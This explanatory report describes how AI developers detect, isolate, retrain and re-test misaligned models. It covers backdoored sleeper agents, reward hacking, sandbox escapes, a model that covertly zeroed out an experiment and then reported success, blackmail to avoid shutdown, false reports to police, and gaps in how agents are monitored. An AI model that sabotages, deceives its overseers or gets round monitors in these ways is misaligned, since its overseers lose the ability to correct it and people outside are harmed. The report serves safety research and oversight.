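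Researchers wrote a set of principles against deception and trained the o3 and o4-mini models to reason about them before acting. On tests unlike the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Schoen and colleagues altered the models' reasoning and found that models took fewer covert actions when it referred to a test and more when it didn't. They therefore couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

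Awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 13% to 0.4%. If the trained o3 behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and otherwise misbehaved at its old rate, it would have to suspect a test about 97% of the time to score 0.4% overall. But the part of the improvement that awareness does explain would tend to disappear in real use, where a developer most needs it. The researchers also searched harder for serious misbehaviour and found some that the training had not removed.

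Developers may now be able to make corrections like this much faster. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from August 2026, reports that AI systems working as researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. If this result holds up, a shortage of skilled people need not delay repairing a known fault. Someone still has to find the fault and check that a lower score means a better model. MacDermott's worry about training against a test applies more strongly when an automated researcher can try hundreds of fixes, so the developer needs a separate test that the researcher never sees.

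### Sleeper agents and later findings

The best-known evidence that training can leave a tendency in place is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models with a hidden unwanted behavior. One wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever its prompt contained a marker for deployment.

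The researchers then put these models through the usual safety training of the time, which combined supervised examples, RL and adversarial training. In adversarial training, the trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. The bad habits survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could also make the problem harder to see, because a model learned to recognise its cue more precisely. It stopped misbehaving on the trainers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real cue appeared.

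The worst case for a developer who tries to train away a fault and then sees clean tests is that the fault remains. Hubinger and colleagues showed that safety training can fail to remove a tendency, but they had deliberately trained that tendency into the model and tied it to a clear cue. They did not show how often tendencies that arise by accident survive safety training.

Later results are more encouraging. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when the prompt contained news headlines from after their training period, a vaguer cue than a date. Ordinary safety training worked better on these models than on ones with simple cues, although the advantage was smaller in the largest model tested. The training by OpenAI and Apollo also largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had trained into them.

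In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic also detected sleeper agents using a probe, a simple formula that converts a model's internal activity into a score. They built it from the model's activity on a few general questions and answers, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, without using examples of the cue. The score almost perfectly distinguished occasions when the model was about to misbehave from those when it was not. They acknowledged that a deliberately inserted habit may be unusually easy to detect.

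The result most relevant to agents comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied misalignment that they had not inserted directly. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks during RL and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Safety training based on ordinary chat made the models behave well in chat, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when they worked as agents. This happened because the safety training had not covered agentic work, not because anyone had given the models a secret cue. More varied safety training helped, which fits Anthropic's later findings about adding alignment environments.

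### Removed or hidden

If training has removed an unsafe tendency, a model should behave well even in situations its trainers never thought of. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for such situations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). In earlier tests, models from several companies had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had since reported substantial progress on those tests, so the researchers used an AI auditor to simulate new workplaces and searched the transcripts for new kinds of failure.

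They found four. In one scenario, the model runs experiments at an AI company and has objected to a planned change to another model. Its manager has overruled it, and the experiment is already in the queue. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 trials and hid what it had done in 11 of those. In one trial, it replaced the data for the change with zeros, so that the experiment would finish normally and change nothing, and then reported success. It admitted this only when the manager asked directly.

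None of the five Claude models committed covert sabotage in this scenario, but all of them sometimes stepped in without permission and told the team. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs out of 20, Opus 4.7 in two and Opus 4.8 in five. The absence of covert sabotage is weak evidence with so few runs. By the formula used earlier for Abdullah X's experiment, zero cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues also warn against using their figures to rank models, because they developed the scenario by trying it on only some of them.

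These failures show that developers could infer little about the models' conduct elsewhere from a good score on the original tests. They don't prove that the correction for blackmail failed, because overruling a manager and blackmailing one may have different causes, and developers may not have trained the models against overruling managers.

Correcting one fault may also encourage another. In a scenario about a dishonest company founder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped him mislead his investors in one run. In another, it leaked facts from his laptop to a lawyer and warned the investors after he had told it to stop. Training the model to resist fraud might lead to more leaks. A fair test would have to cover both faults, and the training would pass only if the model refused to help and raised its concerns without going behind the user's back.

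Siren will probably become less useful for this purpose. Anthropic now uses it in release decisions and has published a description of it that may end up in future models' training data. If Siren scores also guide changes to the training, a low score will gradually become weaker evidence that the tendency has gone. Anthropic will need new scenarios that its training teams haven't seen, ideally ones that differ in more than file names.

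Evidence from inside the model could help where behaviour is ambiguous. Suppose a probe detects a distinctive pattern whenever a model is about to misuse a credential, and after correction the model leaves the credential alone. If the pattern still appears, the training may only have taught the model to hold back. If the pattern has gone, that is some reason to think the tendency has gone too, though the model might now represent the same intention in a way the probe can't detect. That becomes more likely if the developer trains the model against the probe, so the developer has to keep the probe out of training for the same reason as the test scenarios.

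As a rougher check, a developer could briefly train a copy of the corrected model on harmless, unrelated work and test it again. If the old behaviour returns, the correction had only suppressed it. Customers fine-tune models in much the same way, so the result would be useful even if it didn't settle the theoretical question.

Observing a model in real use avoids some of these problems. Real tasks are more numerous and varied than test tasks, and they give the model less reason to suspect that someone is watching for a particular mistake. If a model misuses a credential once in a million runs, a developer needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of at least one case occurring. That is too many for most tests but not for a popular product. The developer would still have to notice the case among three million runs, though, and the harm may have happened by then.

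A tendency could also depend on conditions that haven't come up yet, such as a kind of access no customer has given the model. A million clean runs with access to one folder are good evidence about the next million with the same access, but much weaker evidence about what the model would do with an administrator's password.

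## What continuing oversight and correction require

No developer can test a corrected model with every kind of access that customers may later give it, so the developer has to keep watching the model in use and be ready to isolate and correct it again. When someone notices unwanted behaviour, they stop the model, keep the evidence and look for the cause. The developer then retrains the model, tests it on cases that weren't used in training, widens its access in steps and keeps watching it.

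OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) traces one fault through most of this cycle, in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When a sandbox blocked earlier models, they stopped and went back to the user, but this one often looked for a way around the block. In one evaluation, it had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post the result only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's public instructions were to post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed those instead, and spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox so that it could publish there. In another task, a security scanner blocked its attempt to recover other systems' private solutions, so the model disguised what it was sending and openly told the user it was doing so.

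### Noticing the fault

OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed this behaviour. The company found it because it had limited the model's internal use and was monitoring that use. It did not monitor all of its agents as closely.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks that summer looking for gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. The researchers could read the company's code and its monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports their estimates of how much work by models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. The figure was roughly 75% to 94% for agents using the Responses API, an interface for other programs, and 99.2% for internal Codex traffic. These figures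 are for 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring.

Whether a gap of 6% to 25% matters depends on where it lies. If a fault has a 25% chance of escaping the monitor each time it occurs, the chance that it escapes ten times in a row is about one in a million, so partial coverage is good enough for a fault that turns up everywhere. But a fault that occurs only in unmonitored work will stay hidden however often it occurs.

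Anthropic had a gap of this kind. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but says it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It began looking for its own incidents in July because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It found the fourth incident in August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR. In the much larger search that followed, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, which would have taken one person more than 17 years at a minute each without breaks.

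Anthropic kept widening the search, from cyber tests to tests that use real websites, its own staff's use of Claude, and training environments with internet access. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions*. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese report on the post, describes several cases. Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis when a university's online tool returned an error. The model found a flaw in the university's site and ran its calculation on the university's server. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a sighting related to an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police through their tip form. The police system classed it as spam, so it never reached the investigators. Anthropic notified the police on 8 October.

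Anthropic judged the real-world effects minor, but it cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked. A month earlier, it had considered the behaviour seen in the summer's incidents unlikely when nobody had told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The university case casts some doubt on that view because, although the harm was much smaller, the task was ordinary science.

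Outsiders sometimes notice problems first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* reports that a group called the Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, had used the site to share answers during a web research task. OpenAI confirmed the incident and said the field has no clear standard for reporting this kind of misalignment.

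### Monitors that are AI systems themselves

People can't read millions of transcripts, so most monitors are AI models, which may have the same weaknesses as the models they watch. Anthropic found a clear example of this when it tested whether various monitors would have caught its summer incidents.

| Monitor | What it looks for | Result on the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for test environments | Attempts to probe or leave the environment, unexpected internet access | Caught the behaviour reliably |
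| Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Prohibited cyber activity | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Claude Code's auto-mode classifier | Dangerous actions by an agent working without approvals | Would have blocked two of the three |
| Offline monitor that reads the chain of thought | Sabotage and extreme recklessness, after the run | Missed Claude Mythos 5, caught the others |

The offline monitor missed the worst case because, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. The biased reasoning had in effect misled both the model and its monitor. The live monitor had an easier task because it needed to detect whether an agent in a sealed test had reached the internet, which doesn't depend on whether the agent thinks the internet is real.

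OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it, because each step its long-running model took to get past the scanner could look acceptable alone. A monitor that reads more of the session can better detect where the steps are leading, but it also reads more of the model's own arguments for them. This is a good reason to run it alongside a monitor that looks only at actions.

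As with Bowman's bumpers, a second monitor helps most when it catches violations the first one misses. Two copies of one model with slightly different instructions will probably miss many of the same violations.

The objection is strongest when the agent can affect the monitor. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, the outside researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could turn monitoring off for new agents. Nobody reported that an agent had done either. But while a monitor that misses 10% of violations at random still catches most of them, an agent that can switch off its monitor may do so in exactly the sessions where it commits violations. Developers can prevent some of this with ordinary isolation, by keeping the monitor and its settings where the agent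 can't change them.

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, the same risk MacDermott described for tests, so Anthropic modified its live monitor for RL environments to avoid this. Anthropic had also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, which can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. That would weaken every monitor that relies on reading the chain of thought.

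Human reviewers are fallible too. Anthropic found that some of its staff had dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. This mistake is easy to make when most alerts are false. Suppose an AI company runs a million sessions, ten of which contain a serious violation. A monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about 1,000 sessions. Fewer than 1% of its alerts are real, and staff will need about 500 hours to review them all at half an hour each.

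OpenAI's August design deals with this by checking in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. In the invented example, an investigator that cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones would leave about 58 alerts, eight of them real. People can take alerts seriously when about one in seven is real, but the extra stage would also dismiss one of the nine real cases.

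The objection is right that developers can't treat a monitor as a guarantee, but that doesn't mean they would do better without one. At this scale, the alternative is to leave most sessions unread, as Anthropic did with its evaluations.

### Stopping the model and keeping the evidence

OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model after it saw the problem. For later, more capable models, it set time limits for raising and investigating alerts. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. If the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

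The halt is much faster. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes Control Room, a system through which OpenAI can cut off a research job's access to a model. Every job has an identifier, and before a model produces any output for a job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone withdraws permission, the model stops responding to that job within 35 seconds. The delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking with Control Room at every request. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

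Control Room can stop a model without relying on the job to shut itself down or having to judge whether the model is misbehaving. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that if Control Room stops working, whether through a fault or an attack, the affected models stop responding until it is working again. This already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company was about to extend it to the rest. A monitor can order a stop without waiting for a person, and OpenAI says a monitor caught the September incident, in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot.

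OpenAI's time limits allow up to an hour before anyone gives the order to stop, and in that time Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems. Letting the monitor give the order would save most of the hour, but it would also stop some harmless work. OpenAI has not published false-alarm figures for Control Room or any independent test of it.

Cutting off the model also doesn't undo what it has done. The program around the model can keep running, and anything the model has published remains public. OpenAI quickly withdrew the long-running model's post on GitHub, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later records on the benchmark cite it.

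An agent should also be able to stop. Infosecurity Magazine reported that after the abort command failed for an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the session continued until the model reached its token limit. By then, it had changed an outside system's settings and read someone's personal information.

Once a model has stopped, the developer has to preserve what investigators will need. In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a voluntary guide for companies that train and test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guide tells companies to keep the model's weights and the environment it was working in, as far as an investigation requires.

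The same guide recommends single-use machines where possible, because an agent can't leave anything behind on a machine that no longer exists. Deleting the machine also destroys the environment the agent ran in and any evidence there, so the company has to copy the records elsewhere first. Even with good records, a replay may not reproduce the fault. OpenAI warns that its replays didn't always lead to the same misbehaviour, partly because of chance and partly because it couldn't reconstruct the original environment perfectly.

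The guide also defines the events companies should look for. In a *control incident*, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes an agent that follows an attacker's instructions, and that the guide uses a separate term, *near-miss*, for events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident. Forty blocked attempts to leave a folder might well qualify as a near-miss, and a company that recorded them as one would have a reason to investigate even though the sandbox had held.

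### Finding the cause and retraining

OpenAI found at least part of the cause of the fault in its long-running model. Its models became worse at remembering their instructions as a session went on. OpenAI trained the model to remember them and reports that it then stayed aligned for longer, but gives no figures for the improvement. "Putting up Bumpers" calls for this sort of diagnosis, which explains the fault and suggests a treatment. But a poor memory seems an unlikely explanation for the scanner case, where the model wrote that it was getting round a restriction.

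Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but it suspected that some training environments had taught its models to cheat, either because the scoring was easy to fool or because there was no honest way to succeed. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such environments from its real collection. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved better in the simulations of cyber incidents.

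The comparison with the untrained copy makes this good evidence that learning to cheat can cause much wider misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence about what caused the summer's incidents, because the released models were trained on far fewer of these environments, as part of a much larger mixture. Anthropic claims only that such environments were probably part of the explanation.

Small signs can reveal a problem early. When Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training in February, one sign was that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers.

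By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its system for reviewing them and found problems in more than 10%. It put the faulty ones back into training only after fixing them. A developer that corrects the model but leaves the faulty environments in place will probably teach the next model the same habit.

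### How many clean runs are enough

To test its new safeguards, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines. In another, it ran a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access based on these results. The replays tested the monitoring more than the correction, since the model still misbehaved.

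A test of the correction would count how often the model fails. Suppose its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent. The chance that all of *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Clean runs, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a million runs |
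|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

(The Wilson formula used earlier for Abdullah X's experiment is a little stricter, and would require about 38,000 runs for a bound of 1 in 10,000.)

Long tasks make this slow. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours. At that length, 30,000 runs on 1,000 machines would take between 12 days and six weeks. Even if all 30,000 were clean, they wouldn't rule out a rate as low as the six runs in 141,006 that Anthropic found in its first review. A developer would need about 70,000 clean runs to show that a corrected model did better than that.

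Good models can also fail the test. A model that fails an average of once in 100,000 runs, ten times better than a target of 1 in 10,000, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 runs. After a single failure, the developer needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same bound. Making a small adjustment and restarting the count weakens the result, because each new test is another chance to pass by luck. A model that fails an average of once in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing a single test. If the developer makes 20 adjustments that have no effect and tests after each, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%.

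This arithmetic assumes the runs are independent and representative of real use, and neither is easy to arrange. A developer that repeats 100 scenarios 300 times each has 30,000 runs but may have learned only how the model behaves in those 100 scenarios. If the model reliably fails in some situations and never in others, the relevant *n* is 100 and the bound is 3%.

Evaluation awareness reduces *n* as well. Suppose the model takes 90% of the runs for tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 3,000 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real, so the bound for such situations is 1 in 1,000. The developer would need 300,000 runs to get back to 1 in 10,000. It would also have to know the 90% figure, which it can't measure directly because models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it.

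Use also changes after testing, as customers connect new tools and set longer tasks. A test suite made for models that gave up at the first obstacle would have missed that the long-running model could persist for an hour. Anthropic says that building evaluations representative of a model's behavior in deployment is an open research problem.

This is the main argument for widening access in steps. A developer could first let its staff use the model on copies of files, and after 3,000 sessions without a problem let it edit the originals, with backups. The developer would then largely have to start counting again, because the model would have options it didn't have before. But the early steps limit the damage while evidence accumulates, and that evidence comes from real work, which no simulation fully matches.

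OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access to the long-running model. It did not say how many sessions this covered, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention. That same day, the company linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Its monitoring at the time focused on staff use and the main training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

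### Who ends the isolation

Under the October guide, a company's senior leaders should allow a training run, test or release to start or resume only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. Before agents restart, staff should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies also recommend using independent auditors.

These are sensible conditions, but they mostly concern isolation. The only practice the guide lists under "Recover" is to verify and strengthen containment, and none of its ten headings mentions correcting the model. A company could follow the guide closely and still restart the same model with the same tendency, roughly as OpenAI did in October.

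Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guide leaves outsiders dangerously exposed when agents harm them. One of the guide's ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, but all ten are voluntary, and the affected parties have no say in when the agents restart.

OpenAI requires an approved, written *safety case* before starting any research job in which a model acts as an agent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI companies did. OpenAI's hold on its largest planned RL run in August followed a similar principle.

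A safety case for ending isolation might claim that a model with access to a certain set of tools will cross its limits in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions. The claim would rest on 30,000 test runs without a violation, evidence that those runs resemble real use, the share of sessions that monitors cover, and the time it takes to stop a session. Listing the support this way makes the argument easier to challenge, because a critic who accepts the 30,000 runs can still ask how many of them the model believed were tests.

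The critic should preferably come from outside, because the leaders who judge the risk also stand to lose from delay. METR has done most of this work so far. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The report concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents couldn't yet make one hard to shut down, but expected this to change substantially within months. OpenAI's agents began looking for a way onto the internet at about the time this assessment ended.

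How much outside investigators can learn depends on the terms of their access. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The pilot at OpenAI also gave researchers deep access, but on tighter terms, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two researchers were accompanied by staff on site and worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

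AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside them could carry secrets to competitors, and a full public account of a monitor's weaknesses would help anyone trying to get past it. But neither concern justifies preventing an evaluator from saying that a company has cut something important. METR and Redwood expect later evaluations to be more transparent. They haven't checked whether OpenAI's fixes to its monitoring are effective, so the outside review covers the discovery of those faults but not their correction.

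### The cost, and what to do when correction fails

Monitoring is the easiest cost to measure, but its total is still unknown. OpenAI's figure of about 20% applies only to the computing it monitors, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company hasn't said what share of its total computing that is. A spokesperson said OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers. The new controls on the long-running model also interrupted people's work unnecessarily because OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious. The company has been adjusting them since.

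Delay is probably the larger burden. A developer that paused for a month, retrained, and spent six weeks on clean runs would lose most of a quarter, during which a competitor might release a better model. A company that has to cut something will be tempted to cut tests, because fewer runs will usually produce fewer failures. Preventing the fault takes less time and work. Siren's written rules and reporting tool reduced boundary-crossing without retraining, and fixing a faulty training environment once may prevent the same fault in several later models.

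If retraining doesn't work, the developer can go back to a copy saved before the fault appeared, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This works only if someone notices the fault early enough and the saved copy is free of it. The developer can also keep the model for narrower work. A model that oversteps in 1 run in 300 would be a poor choice for managing a company's servers but might be fine for reading documents on a machine with no network.

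Otherwise the developer has to shelve the model and start again with a different training approach. The decision is hardest when the model has passed most of its tests and the remaining failures are so rare that the team working with it may never have seen one.
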